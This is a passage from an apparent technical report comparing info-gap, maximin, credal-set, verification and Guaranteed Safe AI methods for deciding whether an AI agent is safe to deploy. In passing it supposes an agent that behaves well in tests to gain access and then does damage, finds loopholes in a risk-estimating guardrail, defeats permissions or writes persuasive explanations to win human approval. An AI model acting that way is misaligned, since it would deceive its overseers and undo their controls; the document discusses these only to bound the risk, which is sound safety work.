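Ben-Haim replies that the two methods have different purposes. Worst-case analysis is used to find how bad things could get, which requires somebody to specify a meaningful worst case. Info-gap is used to find how wrong the models can be before outcomes become unacceptable, which requires only a statement of what is acceptable. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB* argues that this suits policy makers, because preferences about outcomes drive their decisions.

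The methods can also recommend different options. Suppose the company knew that neither estimate was wrong by more than one unit. The worst possible rate would then be 10 for the new model and 6 for the older one. Minimising the worst rate would mean choosing the older model, whereas info-gap with a limit of 4.5 would favour the new one.

Sniedovich is right about the mathematics, and *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011), which also relates info-gap to credal sets, accepts that a maximin model can be fully equivalent to an info-gap one. The two analyses give different recommendations because one minimises the failure rate and the other maximises the tolerable error, so the difference does not refute the proof. But Ben-Haim's practical point still holds. The only certain upper limit on an agent's failure rate is failure on every task, and a worst-case analysis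 that allowed for this would reject every agent. A company that knows its requirement but cannot justify a less severe worst case can still calculate robustness.

### Is the analysis too local?

Sniedovich's second, more serious objection is that info-gap examines only the region around the nominal estimate, which under severe uncertainty may be little better than a guess. He proves that widening the total range of possibilities does not change robustness, provided the range already extends slightly beyond the tolerated region. For example, the older model's robustness is 3 whether its true failure rate could be at most 11 in 100,000 or as high as 100%. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory*, adds that the measure is equivalent to the radius of stability, an older concept that engineers have used to measure how far they can disturb a system before it becomes unstable.

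Sniedovich illustrates the problem with an investor who divides money between two assets and needs a return of at least 10. If the nominal returns are 16 and 14, the most robust choice is to put 60% in the first asset, with a robustness of about 7.2. If both are 20, the investor should split the money equally, and the robustness is about 14.1. A severely uncertain investor has no good reason to start from one pair of estimates rather than the other. He argues that if the estimates are good enough for info-gap theory to rely on, the uncertainty is not severe.

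Ben-Haim answers that every theory of robustness starts from the analyst's models, and that this does not make the results local. The analyst can be confident over a wide range of errors if the robustness is large, but only near the estimate if it is small. Deciding whether it is large or small requires judgement, like much of risk analysis.

This reply works better for some problems than for others. When the only uncertain quantity is the agent's failure rate, every rate up to the limit is acceptable and every rate above it is not, so the analysis misses no acceptable rates above the tolerated region. The ranking of options may still change with the estimate, but that need not be harmful. If the older model's nominal rate had been 9 instead of 4, its robustness would have been only 0.5 and the company would have preferred the new model, but a company that had already chosen the older model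 would still have met its limit.

The objection is stronger when several quantities are uncertain. An agent might tolerate large changes in the number of tasks but fail badly after a small change in the kind of task. Sniedovich (2022), in *Review 2-2022*, calls the region that the analysis does not examine its "No-man's Land". For an agent that may meet unfamiliar tasks, this region could contain most of the danger.

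Even with a single quantity, robustness cannot show whether the true error is likely to be within the tolerated range. Under the Jeffreys prior, the error in the agent's estimated failure rate has a 16% chance of exceeding 100%. If live tasks did not resemble the tests and the agent failed on 1 in 1,000 of them, its failure rate would be 20 times the nominal estimate. To interpret a tolerance of 100%, a reader needs some idea of which errors are plausible, which info-gap theory omits by design. In a passage that Sniedovich quotes, Ben-Haim wrote of info-gap models that "we can make no heuristic or lexical judgments of likelihood".

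Critics other than Sniedovich have similar doubts. *Severe uncertainty and info‐gap decision theory* (Hayes, Barry and colleagues, 2013) reviewed the theory's use in ecology. As Sniedovich reports, they were concerned about its sensitivity to the initial estimate, its local analysis, arbitrary choices in the error model, and users' unjustified appeals to plausibility. They asked future users to explain why the method should give useful answers in their case. Safety cases should sensibly meet the same condition. The company could meet it for the calculation that found a 5% tolerance, because so small a tolerance is a warning however the errors are distributed. A large tolerance would need separate evidence that the nominal estimate was roughly right.

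### Little use in AI safety

Info-gap theory has had little or no influence on AI safety or AI regulation, and no published safety case for a frontier AI system appears to use it. One of the closest applications, *Robust Satisficing Decision Making for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Complex Missions*, treats the probabilities that a drone's actions will have their intended effects as uncertain and looks for mission plans that tolerate large errors in them. This method plans an autonomous system's actions but does not assess whether the system is safe enough to deploy.

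Work on AI risk has paid more attention to related methods than to info-gap itself. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) discusses robust decision making, which compares options by how well they perform across many possible futures. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites a handbook on deep uncertainty that includes a chapter by Ben-Haim.

Info-gap has probably been neglected partly because it needs a definite requirement, and AI developers' frameworks often do not state one in numbers. A company cannot calculate how much error its decision tolerates until it specifies an acceptable failure rate.

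## Worst-case bounds over a set of possibilities

A worst-case set bound is a limit on harm that holds for every possibility in a stated set, such as every action the agent could take. Suppose the company runs its service on 50 identical replicas that share the traffic equally. The agent has permission to change only one replica, and a person must approve each change before it reaches the other 49. If the permissions hold, the agent can take down at most 2% of capacity, whatever it does.

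The bound is 2% whether the agent fails on one task in a million or on every task, so the company does not have to choose a prior or decide how closely its tests resemble the live work. The bound also holds against an adversarial agent. If an agent behaved well in tests to gain access and then tried to do damage, its clean test record would be worthless as evidence, but it still could not take down more than one replica. Reviewers can check the argument by reading the permission settings and trying to get around them, without agreeing on what the agent is likely to do.

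### Wald's maximin and robust optimisation

The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case, between 1939 and 1950. If *f*(*d*, *s*) is the payoff of option *d* in state *s* of the world, the best worst case is

max over *d* of [min over *s* of *f*(*d*, *s*)]

Gamma-maximin reduces to this rule if the credal set contains every distribution over the states. Suppose the company faces these monthly payoffs, in thousands of dollars:

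| | Agent behaves well | Agent does its worst |
|---|---|---|
| Access to all 50 replicas | 100 | −5,000 |
| Access to one replica | 60 | −40 |
| No agent | 0 | 0 |

Under Wald's rule, the company would use no agent, because that option's worst payoff, 0, is the highest of the three. The rule excludes any agent that could cause a net loss, however small. A safety case usually needs only a limit on the worst case, which is less strict. If the company can tolerate a loss of $100,000, it rules out access to all 50 replicas but can still choose access to one, which is more profitable than using no agent if the agent behaves well.

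Robust optimisation works in this way. It looks for the best plan among those that meet a requirement for every member of a set U. Suppose ten customers use the service, each needing between 4 and 6 replicas, and the company wants the smallest number of replicas *n* that can serve them all after losing one:

minimise *n*, subject to *n* − 1 ≥ demand, for every demand in U

If U allows all ten customers to peak together, demand can reach 60 and the company needs 61 replicas. If the company can show that no more than three ever peak together, demand cannot exceed 10 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 46, and 47 replicas are enough. The company's 50 replicas can therefore lose one and still meet peak demand under the narrower set, but under the wider set they could not meet it even if the agent did nothing.

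### Bounding the output of a neural network

The permissions limit harm without anyone having to examine the agent's internals. Sometimes a safety case instead needs a bound on a neural network's output that holds for every input in some range. Testing cannot prove such a bound, because even a single continuous input can take infinitely many values.

Suppose a small network decides how many replicas to add or remove as traffic changes. Its input *x* measures how far traffic is from normal, from −1 (very quiet) to 1 (very busy). The network has two neurons, each of which replaces negative values with zero, and its output is the size of the change:

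- neuron A = max(0, *x*)
- neuron B = max(0, −*x*)
- output = A + B

The company wants to prove that the output never exceeds one replica. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes a range for each neuron and combines the ranges. A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit, because it allows for both neurons reaching 1 together. A reaches 1 only when *x* is 1, and B only when *x* is −1.

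One remedy is to split the range of inputs. B is zero when *x* is between 0 and 1, and A is zero when *x* is between −1 and 0. The output is at most 1 in each case, which proves the limit for the whole range. This technique, called branch and bound, can become very slow, because a network with 300 such neurons has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off neurons.

The other remedy is to track how each neuron depends on *x*. When *x* is between −1 and 1, A never rises above the straight line (*x* + 1)/2, and B never rises above (1 − *x*)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves the limit without any splitting. In deeper networks these lines are usually too loose alone, so the best tools combine them with branch and bound.

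Reachability analysis extends such bounds over time. Suppose that after each adjustment the new value of *x* is half of A minus half of B. The intervals for A and B put the new value between −0.5 and 0.5, inside the range where *x* started, so *x* stays in that range after any number of adjustments. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) describes the same kind of proof for a car's automatic emergency braking. Engineers identify a set of known safe states and prove that braking from any of them leads to another state in the set.

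### What verification can reach

An annual competition shows how far such tools have come. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, reported on eight teams, and the 2026 competition ranked 13 tools. These are some of the 2026 tasks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe them:

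| Network | Parameters | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for sentences sent to chatbots | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice is right across whole ranges of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformer | about 70,000 | Tiny changes to every pixel do not change the label |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change the label |

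The number of parameters is only a rough guide to difficulty. Some of the tasks for VGG-16, a large network, change only a single pixel, while the vision transformer task uses networks cut to two or three layers because transformers are so hard to verify.

Even for small images, provable performance is well below measured performance. One network, trained to be easy to verify, labelled 84% of test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a leading tool could also prove that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For another network of the same design, tested against changes of up to 8/255, 57% of labels were correct and 35% were also provably robust. Across six networks, the tool failed to finish within the 1,000-second limit on about 5% of 60,000 attempts.

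The tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required evidence. The winner gave one such answer, the fourth-placed tool 94, and an early prototype 955. The tools also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the result in borderline cases. The organisers eventually want tools to produce a proof with every claim of safety that others can check. Such proofs seem essential if a safety case is to rely on these tools.

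Language models need a different approach, because the same prompt can produce many replies. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) describes a verifier that explores a tree of possible replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and passes each finished reply to a fixed checker. Suppose replies with a total probability of 90% have passed the check, replies with 4% have failed, and 6% remain unexplored. The probability of a reply that fails the check must therefore be between 4% and 10%. The probabilities come directly from the language model, so the bound does not depend on anyone's prior.

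The researchers verified models with up to 70 billion parameters, about 500 times as many as VGG-16, in about two minutes per prompt. But each calculation covers only one prompt, and the replies were at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words) long. The researchers counted a prompt as safe if the model had at least a 90% probability of giving an acceptable reply. When the largest model completed computer code after adversarial instructions, the verifier proved 25 of 300 prompts safe and 155 risky, and could not decide the other 120.

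This falls far short of what the company needs. Its limit of 1 in 10,000 would require a 99.99% probability of acceptable behaviour. An agent may write many thousands of tokens during one task, and the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

A company that cannot verify a large model might still be able to verify what the model proposes to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

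For the agent, the world model might describe how the replicas respond to each command. The specification would be that no unapproved command affects more than one replica, and the verifier would check each command before it ran. This doesn't require a theory of how the agent thinks. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a good player's strategy.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from level 0 (none) to level 5 (a specification that holds in all possible worlds), and specifications from level 0 (none) to level 7 (everything people might want in every context). Verifiers range from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Automated testing that searches for failures without looking inside the system is at level 4, and they think a strong guarantee needs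 level 8 or above. They support theory over trial and error with the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better understanding of engineering cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

The proposal allows a world model to describe a set of possibilities instead of making exact predictions. People, for example, are too complicated for a model that is both accurate and readable, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving the world model a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them.

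Their applications range from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. The modest ones seem much more convincing. They include machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. A proof that the login system works would directly support the company's 2% bound.

### Criticisms and replies

The most common objection is that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world. The critic Andrew Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose software was guaranteed to run as designed. The guarantee did not cover the landing itself or rule out a transistor failure in the computer. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply defending the proposal, accepts that no model is perfect but argues that a model can be inexact without being wrong. For example, a model that places a temperature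 below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45 degrees. The reply also recommends monitoring the system and switching to a simpler backup if events do not match the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues had already shown how to allow for an unreliable model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 10,000 steps, this bound is about 99% if ε is one in a million, but only about 37% if ε is one in 10,000. A company that has proved its plan safe in the model therefore still has to estimate how often the model is wrong.

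Dickson also expects any guarantees to cover only short periods, but according to the reply, even these are useful. The company could let an advanced controller act as long as a simpler backup could still return the system to safety after the next step or two, repeating the check as it goes. For the agent, this might mean confirming before each command that the company can restore the replica. This works well for replicas, but it would not help with irreversible harm, such as a leak of customers' data.

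Human behaviour is the harder problem. In the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one critic asked how anybody could construct a set of human reactions wide enough to be reliable, or a specification that would stop an AI system from exploiting human psychology. If nobody can, the critic asked, what share of economically valuable work could the method cover? The company has this problem with the person who approves the agent's changes. The set of all possible reactions includes approving whatever the agent asks for, so in the worst case the approval step provides no protection.

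A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes another critic, who calls it "risible" to claim that useful approximations of this kind are feasible and adds that monitoring would be pointless if anyone believed the guarantee. The remark about monitoring is unfair, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring tests whether that model still holds. The commenter agrees that much of the plan is undeveloped but thinks the part about software security is worth keeping. That seems about right, because software, unlike people, follows exact rules.

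Work on the proposal still consists mostly of building tools. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the proposal appeared, has funded many projects. LawZero, a non-profit that co-author Yoshua Bengio founded in 2025, pursues a related approach. No published guarantee appears to cover a general-purpose agent doing open-ended work.

Supporters expect AI to do much of the modelling and proving. The 2026 verification competition offers some evidence for this. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written by an AI under a programmer's direction, and it made no recorded mistakes. But writing a tool for verifying small networks is a much narrower job than modelling a company's production systems.

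### The most harmful plausible theory

Evidence can also help decide what belongs in the set. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a committee whose members hold different theories about the world. One of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of an action's risk, it may outvote the member who correctly foresees harm. Using the highest estimate cannot understate the risk, but one extreme member could then determine the result, as with gamma-maximin. The method therefore removes theories that the evidence has made implausible.

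It starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates these by Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The bound is

P(harm under the true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) under any theory kept

If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for all actions and at all times. The true theory produced the evidence, so the evidence is unlikely to count heavily against it. The chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ.

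Suppose the agent proposes an unfamiliar command, and the company has three theories about it.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Outages per 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| The command only removes old logs | 70% | 1 |
| It also slows the database | 25% | 10 |
| It deletes shared data | 5% | 2,000 |

The average is about 103 outages per 10,000 uses. With α at 0.1, the method drops the third theory, whose 5% is less than a tenth of the total, and gives a bound of 10. With α at 0.01, it keeps all three and gives a bound of 2,000. Setting α too high can therefore make a method designed for caution less cautious than the average. If the true theory had a prior of 10% and the company wanted 95% confidence in the bound, it would have to set α below 0.005, and it would then reject the command.

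The bound is guaranteed only if the true theory is among the candidates and has a prior above zero, since no evidence can raise a prior of zero. The company also needs accurate probabilities for the theories, and these are very hard to compute for realistic theories. A simpler version of the bound, for independent observations, does not need α and holds once there is enough evidence, but the theorem does not specify how much is enough.

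Bengio and colleagues tested the method in a game with ten possible actions. The reward for each action depended on ten hidden binary digits, so there were 1,024 possible theories. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. A guardrail blocked any action whose estimated chance of causing an explosion was above a threshold. The researchers ran 10,000 games of up to 25 steps for each setting.

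When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. Explosions were frequent when α was close to 1 because the guardrail rarely blocked anything. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, guardrails with a high α usually underestimated the danger. At intermediate values of α, the method performed about as well as a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Each theory started with a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so the formal guarantee would hold with 95% confidence only if α were below about 0.00005, where the guardrail is overcautious.

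Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when its threshold was 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk at each of 25 steps has a 93% chance of causing an explosion, so the risk limit for each action has to be much stricter than the limit for the whole task.

The researchers list overcaution and the amount of computation required among the unsolved problems. They also ask how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in a guardrail that uses a neural network to estimate risk. This may be the most serious problem, because an agent that searches for permitted actions will tend to find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

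### How wide to draw the set

If the company's set includes an agent that can defeat the permission system, the worst case is the loss of all 50 replicas, and the company can approve nothing. If it includes only the behaviour seen in the 10,000 clean tests, the worst case is no outages. That bound is correct for the set but uninformative, because the set leaves out everything the company is worried about. Nuclear engineers make a similar choice when they select design-basis accidents, the accidents that a plant must be able to withstand.

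The set behind the 2% bound is a good compromise because the permission system enforces its boundary. This spares the company from guessing which behaviours are plausible, but it must still check that the boundary holds. If the replicas copy data from one another, a deletion on one could spread to all 50. Ten copies of the agent, each with its own replica, could take down 20% of capacity. The agent might also find a password that gives it wider access. Rueß and Burton warn that nobody can fully specify an open environment in advance, and a production system that many people keep changing poses some of the same difficulty.

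If the other 49 replicas can serve every customer, an outage can happen only if the permissions fail or a person approves a harmful change. The chance of an outage on a task is therefore at most the sum of the chances of these two events, as in the sum-of-doubts rule. Suppose the permissions fail on at most 0.2 tasks in 10,000, and people approve a harmful change on at most 0.5. The agent then causes at most 0.7 outages per 10,000 tasks, which is within the company's limit.

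The company still needs evidence for both figures, but neither depends on the agent being reliable. The permission system is ordinary software that engineers can test and perhaps verify, and the company can measure its reviewers by giving them changes it knows are harmful. Some of these should come with a persuasive explanation, since a capable agent could write one.

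## Where the four methods agree and where they differ

One inequality covers all four methods. The analyst takes a set M of probability distributions and checks whether expected harm stays within a limit *L* under every one of them:

max over P in M of E_P[harm] ≤ *L*

E_P[harm] is the expected harm if P is the right distribution. The methods differ in what M contains.

- With a single distribution, M has one member, so there is only one expected harm to compare with the limit.
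- With a credal set, M contains every distribution that the evidence allows. In conservative Bayesian inference, these are all the priors that fit the assessor's stated beliefs, after updating.
- With a worst-case set bound, M contains every distribution over the stated possibilities. Expected harm is a weighted average of the harms in the set, so it cannot exceed the worst of them. A distribution that puts all its weight on the worst possibility reaches that maximum, so the probabilities make no difference.
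- With info-gap, there is a whole family of sets. For each *h*, M contains every distribution over U(*h*), and the result is the largest *h* at which the inequality still holds.

For example, the company thinks there is a 5% chance that live work does not resemble its tests, and it needs a failure rate *f* for that case. With the Jeffreys prior, the expected number of failures per 10,000 tasks is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × *f*.

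| Values allowed for *f* (per 10,000 tasks) | Method | Highest expected failures per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single distribution | 0.975 |
| 9.5 to 10.5 | Info-gap, at its robustness of 5% | 1 |
| 10 to 20 | Credal set | 1.475 |
| 0 to 10,000 | Worst case over *f* | about 500 |

The formula is the same in every row, and only the range of *f* changes. Even the last row keeps the 5% as a probability, so it is not a pure worst-case bound.

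### When info-gap and gamma-maximin choose the same option

With gamma-maximin, the analyst fixes the set of distributions and picks the option with the lowest worst-case expected loss. With info-gap, the analyst fixes the acceptable loss and finds how large the set can be. In *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds*, Matthias Troffaes and John Paul Gosling proved that the two methods choose the same option under fairly mild conditions.

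Let *L\**(*h*) be the lowest worst-case expected loss that any option achieves at a given *h*. Info-gap with limit *L* and gamma-maximin at *h* agree if *L\**(*h*) equals *L* and *L\** rises immediately above *h*. The theorem holds for any family of credal sets in which each set includes all the smaller ones, even if the sets don't contain every distribution over U(*h*).

The company's choice between a new AI model and an older one meets these conditions. In failures per 100,000 tasks, the worst rate is 1 + 9*h* for the new model and 4 + 2*h* for the older one. With a limit of 10, info-gap selects the older model, with a robustness of 3. At *h* = 3, gamma-maximin also selects it, because its worst rate is 10 and the new model's is 28. With a limit of 4.5, info-gap selects the new model, with a robustness of 0.39. At that *h*, gamma-maximin also selects the new model, because its worst rate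 is 4.5 and the older model's is about 4.8. The two methods seemed to conflict earlier only because the worst-case analysis used an *h* of 1.

Troffaes and Gosling give a counterexample for each condition. In one, the worst-case losses of two options jump at *h* = 1, from 1 to 4 for option A and from 2 to 5 for option B. With a limit of 3, both have a robustness of 1, so info-gap ranks them equally, although A's worst-case loss is lower at every *h*. An AI agent's losses could easily jump like this, since a command that reaches shared data might take down all 50 replicas at once. In the other counterexample, A's worst-case loss is zero until *h* passes 1, and B's is zero until *h* passes 2. Gamma-maximin at *h* = 1 ranks them equally, whereas info-gap with a limit of zero sensibly ranks B higher.

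A second theorem concerns maximality, which rejects an option only if some other option is better under every distribution in the set. If *L\** keeps rising from 0 to *h*, every option that info-gap selects over that range is maximal at *h*. A reviewer who only wants to discard clearly inferior options can therefore use an info-gap analysis to find some, and occasionally all, of the options that remain.

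### Testing a herd for disease

Their worked example is a herd of 250 imported animals. Inspectors test *m* of them and destroy the herd if any test is positive. Destroying it costs 100,000 units, letting an infection through costs 10 million, and testing costs 1,000(*m* − 1)², so ten tests cost 81,000. The main uncertainty is the probability that any one animal is infected.

| Method | Input | Animals to test |
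|---|---|---|
| Single distribution | Beta prior with a mean infection probability of 0.16% | 10 |
| Info-gap | Expected cost of at most 3 million | 10 |
| Gamma-maximin | Infection probability anywhere from 0 to 0.148% | 10 |
| Maximality | The same range | any number from 1 to 10 |

The highest infection probability at which ten tests keep the expected cost within 3 million is 0.148%. Maximality also retains the options with fewer tests because the infection probability might be almost zero, in which case extra tests would waste money.

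Troffaes and Gosling are not very surprised by the match with the single distribution, because its prior is about as pessimistic as the info-gap range. Changing the inputs made much more difference than changing the method. With a prior mean of 0.02%, the single-distribution answer fell from ten tests to two. The info-gap answer rose from two tests to 13 as the acceptable cost went from 0.5 million to 4 million.

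### One dike and four representations

Researchers working with Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, applied interval analysis, possibility theory, evidence theory and probability theory to several simple test problems (Oberkampf, Helton and Johnson, 2003, *An exploration of alternative approaches to the representation of uncertainty*). Interval analysis uses only the range of each input. Possibility theory grades how far the evidence counts against each value, and evidence theory is the Dempster–Shafer theory behind Lohn's Belief and Plausibility. The results could look very different even though all four methods started from the same information.

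Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the detailed example of a coastal dike that is faced with heavy blocks and fails if waves push them away. Eight quantities, such as the thickness of the blocks, are known only as ranges. Interval analysis put the yearly probability of failure between 0 and 4.3%, and possibility theory and evidence theory added nothing to this. The probabilistic analysis, which gave each quantity a uniform distribution over its range, found only about a 9% chance that the failure probability was above zero. None of 10,000 random combinations of values produced a failure probability above about 1.8%.

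The study did not recommend a decision, but the choice of method could easily determine one. If a regulator accepted a failure probability of up to 2% a year, the interval analysis could not show that the dike was safe enough, while the uniform distributions would make it look almost certainly safe. The 4.3% failure probability appeared only when the researchers tried all 256 combinations of the ranges' endpoints. A probability that high requires several quantities to be near the unfavourable ends of their ranges at the same time, which is rare if the quantities are independent and uniformly distributed, but nobody had evidence for either assumption.

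A little more information brought the methods' answers much closer together. The researchers replaced three of the ranges with five overlapping, equally weighted intervals each, as five experts might provide. Evidence theory then put the chance that the failure probability exceeded 2% between 0 and 2.4%, compared with 0 to 100% before. Collecting five opinions may therefore be a better use of a reviewer's time than arguing about which theory to apply.

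### Water supply in Sussex

In *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management*, Roach, Kapelan and colleagues applied both methods to a water-stressed part of southern England. They combined 72 supply scenarios with four demand scenarios, making 288 possible futures over 50 years. A plan consisted of new reservoirs, pipelines and other works, with a start date for each. It passed a scenario if the risk of a water shortage was no higher than in the previous 50 years.

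Their version of robust optimisation measured the share of all 288 scenarios that a plan passed, and searched for the cheapest plan at each level of that share. This is less strict than the robust optimisation described earlier, which requires a plan to work in every scenario. Their info-gap analysis ranked the scenarios by severity, started from the middle one, and worked outwards through neighbouring scenarios until it met failures in every direction. A plan's score was the share of scenarios that the analysis reached and the plan passed.

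Info-gap plans often began with a large reservoir costing £47.8 million to build. Robust optimisation plans usually began with a £36.7 million scheme to reuse treated waste water and added other sources later. The robust optimisation plans were cheaper at every level of robustness. All plans from both methods with a robustness above 60% included a new river abstraction point and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir.

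Much of the difference came from an effect that Roach and colleagues call blocking. A plan might fail a scenario ranked as mild because the drought comes early, yet pass one ranked as more severe. Info-gap stops at the failure and does not count the scenarios beyond it that the plan would pass. Moving the starting point made little difference to the more robust plans.

Neither score seems ideal for a safety case. Blocking penalises a plan because 50 years of river flows have been reduced to a single severity ranking. But counting scenarios gives each one equal weight, which amounts to using a uniform distribution when the probabilities are supposed to be unknown. A plan that passed all 288 scenarios would score 100% on both measures, so the scores can differ only for plans that fail in at least one scenario.

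Roach and colleagues also cite a comparison by Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013), in which info-gap and robust decision making selected different water plans. That study expanded all the uncertain quantities in proportion, so its info-gap analysis left out some combinations of their values.

### Climate policy

*Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty* (Hall, Lempert and colleagues, 2012) compared info-gap with robust decision making by using both to evaluate paths for greenhouse gas emissions. The climate might have a threshold beyond which damage rises sharply, and nobody knows where it is. The two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations". They differed in the order of the analysis and in how they treated gains, losses and imprecise probabilities.

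Sniedovich reviewed a draft of this study in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2011). The draft considered four strategies and 2,662 combinations of uncertain values, and its threshold was a possible collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents. He objected that, with so few combinations, the researchers could have checked every strategy against all of them instead of searching outwards from an estimate. This objection is fair, and it also applies to the 288 scenarios in Sussex.

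Sniedovich adds that Hall and a co-author had earlier defended the outward search by assuming that values become less likely the further they are from the estimate. This assumption would justify starting at the estimate, but it is a judgement about likelihood, which info-gap is supposed to avoid.

Other climate studies kept the model and changed the decision rule. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) found that avoiding regret rather than maximising expected outcomes favours faster emissions cuts, because weak policy has much worse consequences if the assumptions behind it are wrong. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) ranked policies under several rules and found that attitudes to uncertainty mattered as much as the discount rate, the subject of a much better-known dispute.

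Römer, Huang and Römer (2025) varied both the decision rule and the model weights. Maximising expected utility across a range of climate models led to full decarbonisation from 2075, although only 30% of the models led to this result when used alone. Concern for robustness increased the recommended cuts, while giving more weight to climate models with better historical records reduced them.

### Verdicts on the agent

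The table below collects the main verdicts on the company's agent. All rates are per 10,000 tasks, and the limit is 1.

| Method | What the company had to assume | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single distribution | Jeffreys prior; tests resemble live work | Expected rate of 0.5 | Deploy |
| Single distribution | Uniform prior; 5% chance that tests do not resemble live work, with a rate of 10 if so | Expected rate of 1.45 | Do not deploy |
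| Credal set | Either prior; the same 5%, with a rate of 10 to 20 | Expected rate of 0.98 to 1.95 | Do not deploy |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 90% initial confidence in a rate of 0.1 or less; tests resemble live work | Expected rate of at most 0.14 | Deploy |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | 10% initial confidence; otherwise the same | Expected rate of at most 1.2 | Do not deploy |
| Info-gap | Nominal rate of 0.5; tests resemble live work | Tolerates a 100% error | Deploy, if reviewers accept the margin |
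| Info-gap | Jeffreys prior; 5% doubt about the tests, with a nominal rate of 10 if they do not apply | Tolerates a 5% error in the 10 | Do not deploy |
| Worst-case set bound | Agent has full access and may do anything | Loss of all 50 replicas | Do not deploy |
| Worst-case set bound | Agent can change one replica; the other 49 can serve every customer; permissions fail on at most 0.2 tasks and people approve harmful changes on at most 0.5 | Loss of 2% of capacity if the permissions and approvals work; at most 0.7 outages | Deploy with these restrictions |

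The method alone does not determine the decision. Three of the four methods each produce both verdicts, and the fourth, the credal set, would also approve the agent if the company were sure that the tests resembled live work.

### Mathematics and assumptions

Proofs can settle the disputes that are mathematical, such as the one over how info-gap relates to maximin. Blocking in the Sussex study follows from how the analysts ordered the scenarios, so anyone can check it without knowing anything about future rainfall.

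The disagreement about the agent is mostly about *f*, the failure rate on work that the tests do not resemble. Conservative Bayesian inference gave a comfortable bound of 0.14 because it assumed that the tests applied. If the company includes the 5% doubt about that assumption and allows *f* to be as high as 20, the bound becomes 0.95 × 0.14 + 0.05 × 20, about 1.13, and the agent fails. The company cannot find *f* through better mathematics, so it would have to learn it from supervised live work or restrict the agent so that the decision no longer depends on it.

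People who agree on the set of distributions may still disagree about how cautious to be. For the same herd and range of infection probabilities, gamma-maximin requires ten tests and maximality permits one. Choosing between these rules is a judgement about who should bear the risk of being wrong, so a regulator should make it. The regulator should preferably do so before seeing the results, because a developer that can choose the rule afterwards can usually find one that its system passes.

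## Turning expert disagreement into a statement of risk

The company with the agent could ask experts for the figures it lacks. Suppose two advisers estimate the probability that its tests do not resemble the live work, and they answer 0.1% and 25%. Two groups of forecasters have disagreed by this much, giving the same two figures as their median estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

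The company could average the two answers, which gives about 12.6%. It could instead use logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the odds and gives about 1.8%. Or it could keep both answers as the ends of a credal set. As before, suppose the agent fails on 0.5 tasks in 10,000 if the tests resemble the live work and on 10 if they do not.

| Treatment | Probability that the tests do not apply | Expected failures per 10,000 tasks | Within the limit of 1? |
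|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 12.6% | 1.7 | no |
| Logarithmic pooling | 1.8% | 0.67 | yes |
| Credal set | 0.1% to 25% | 0.51 to 2.9 | unclear |

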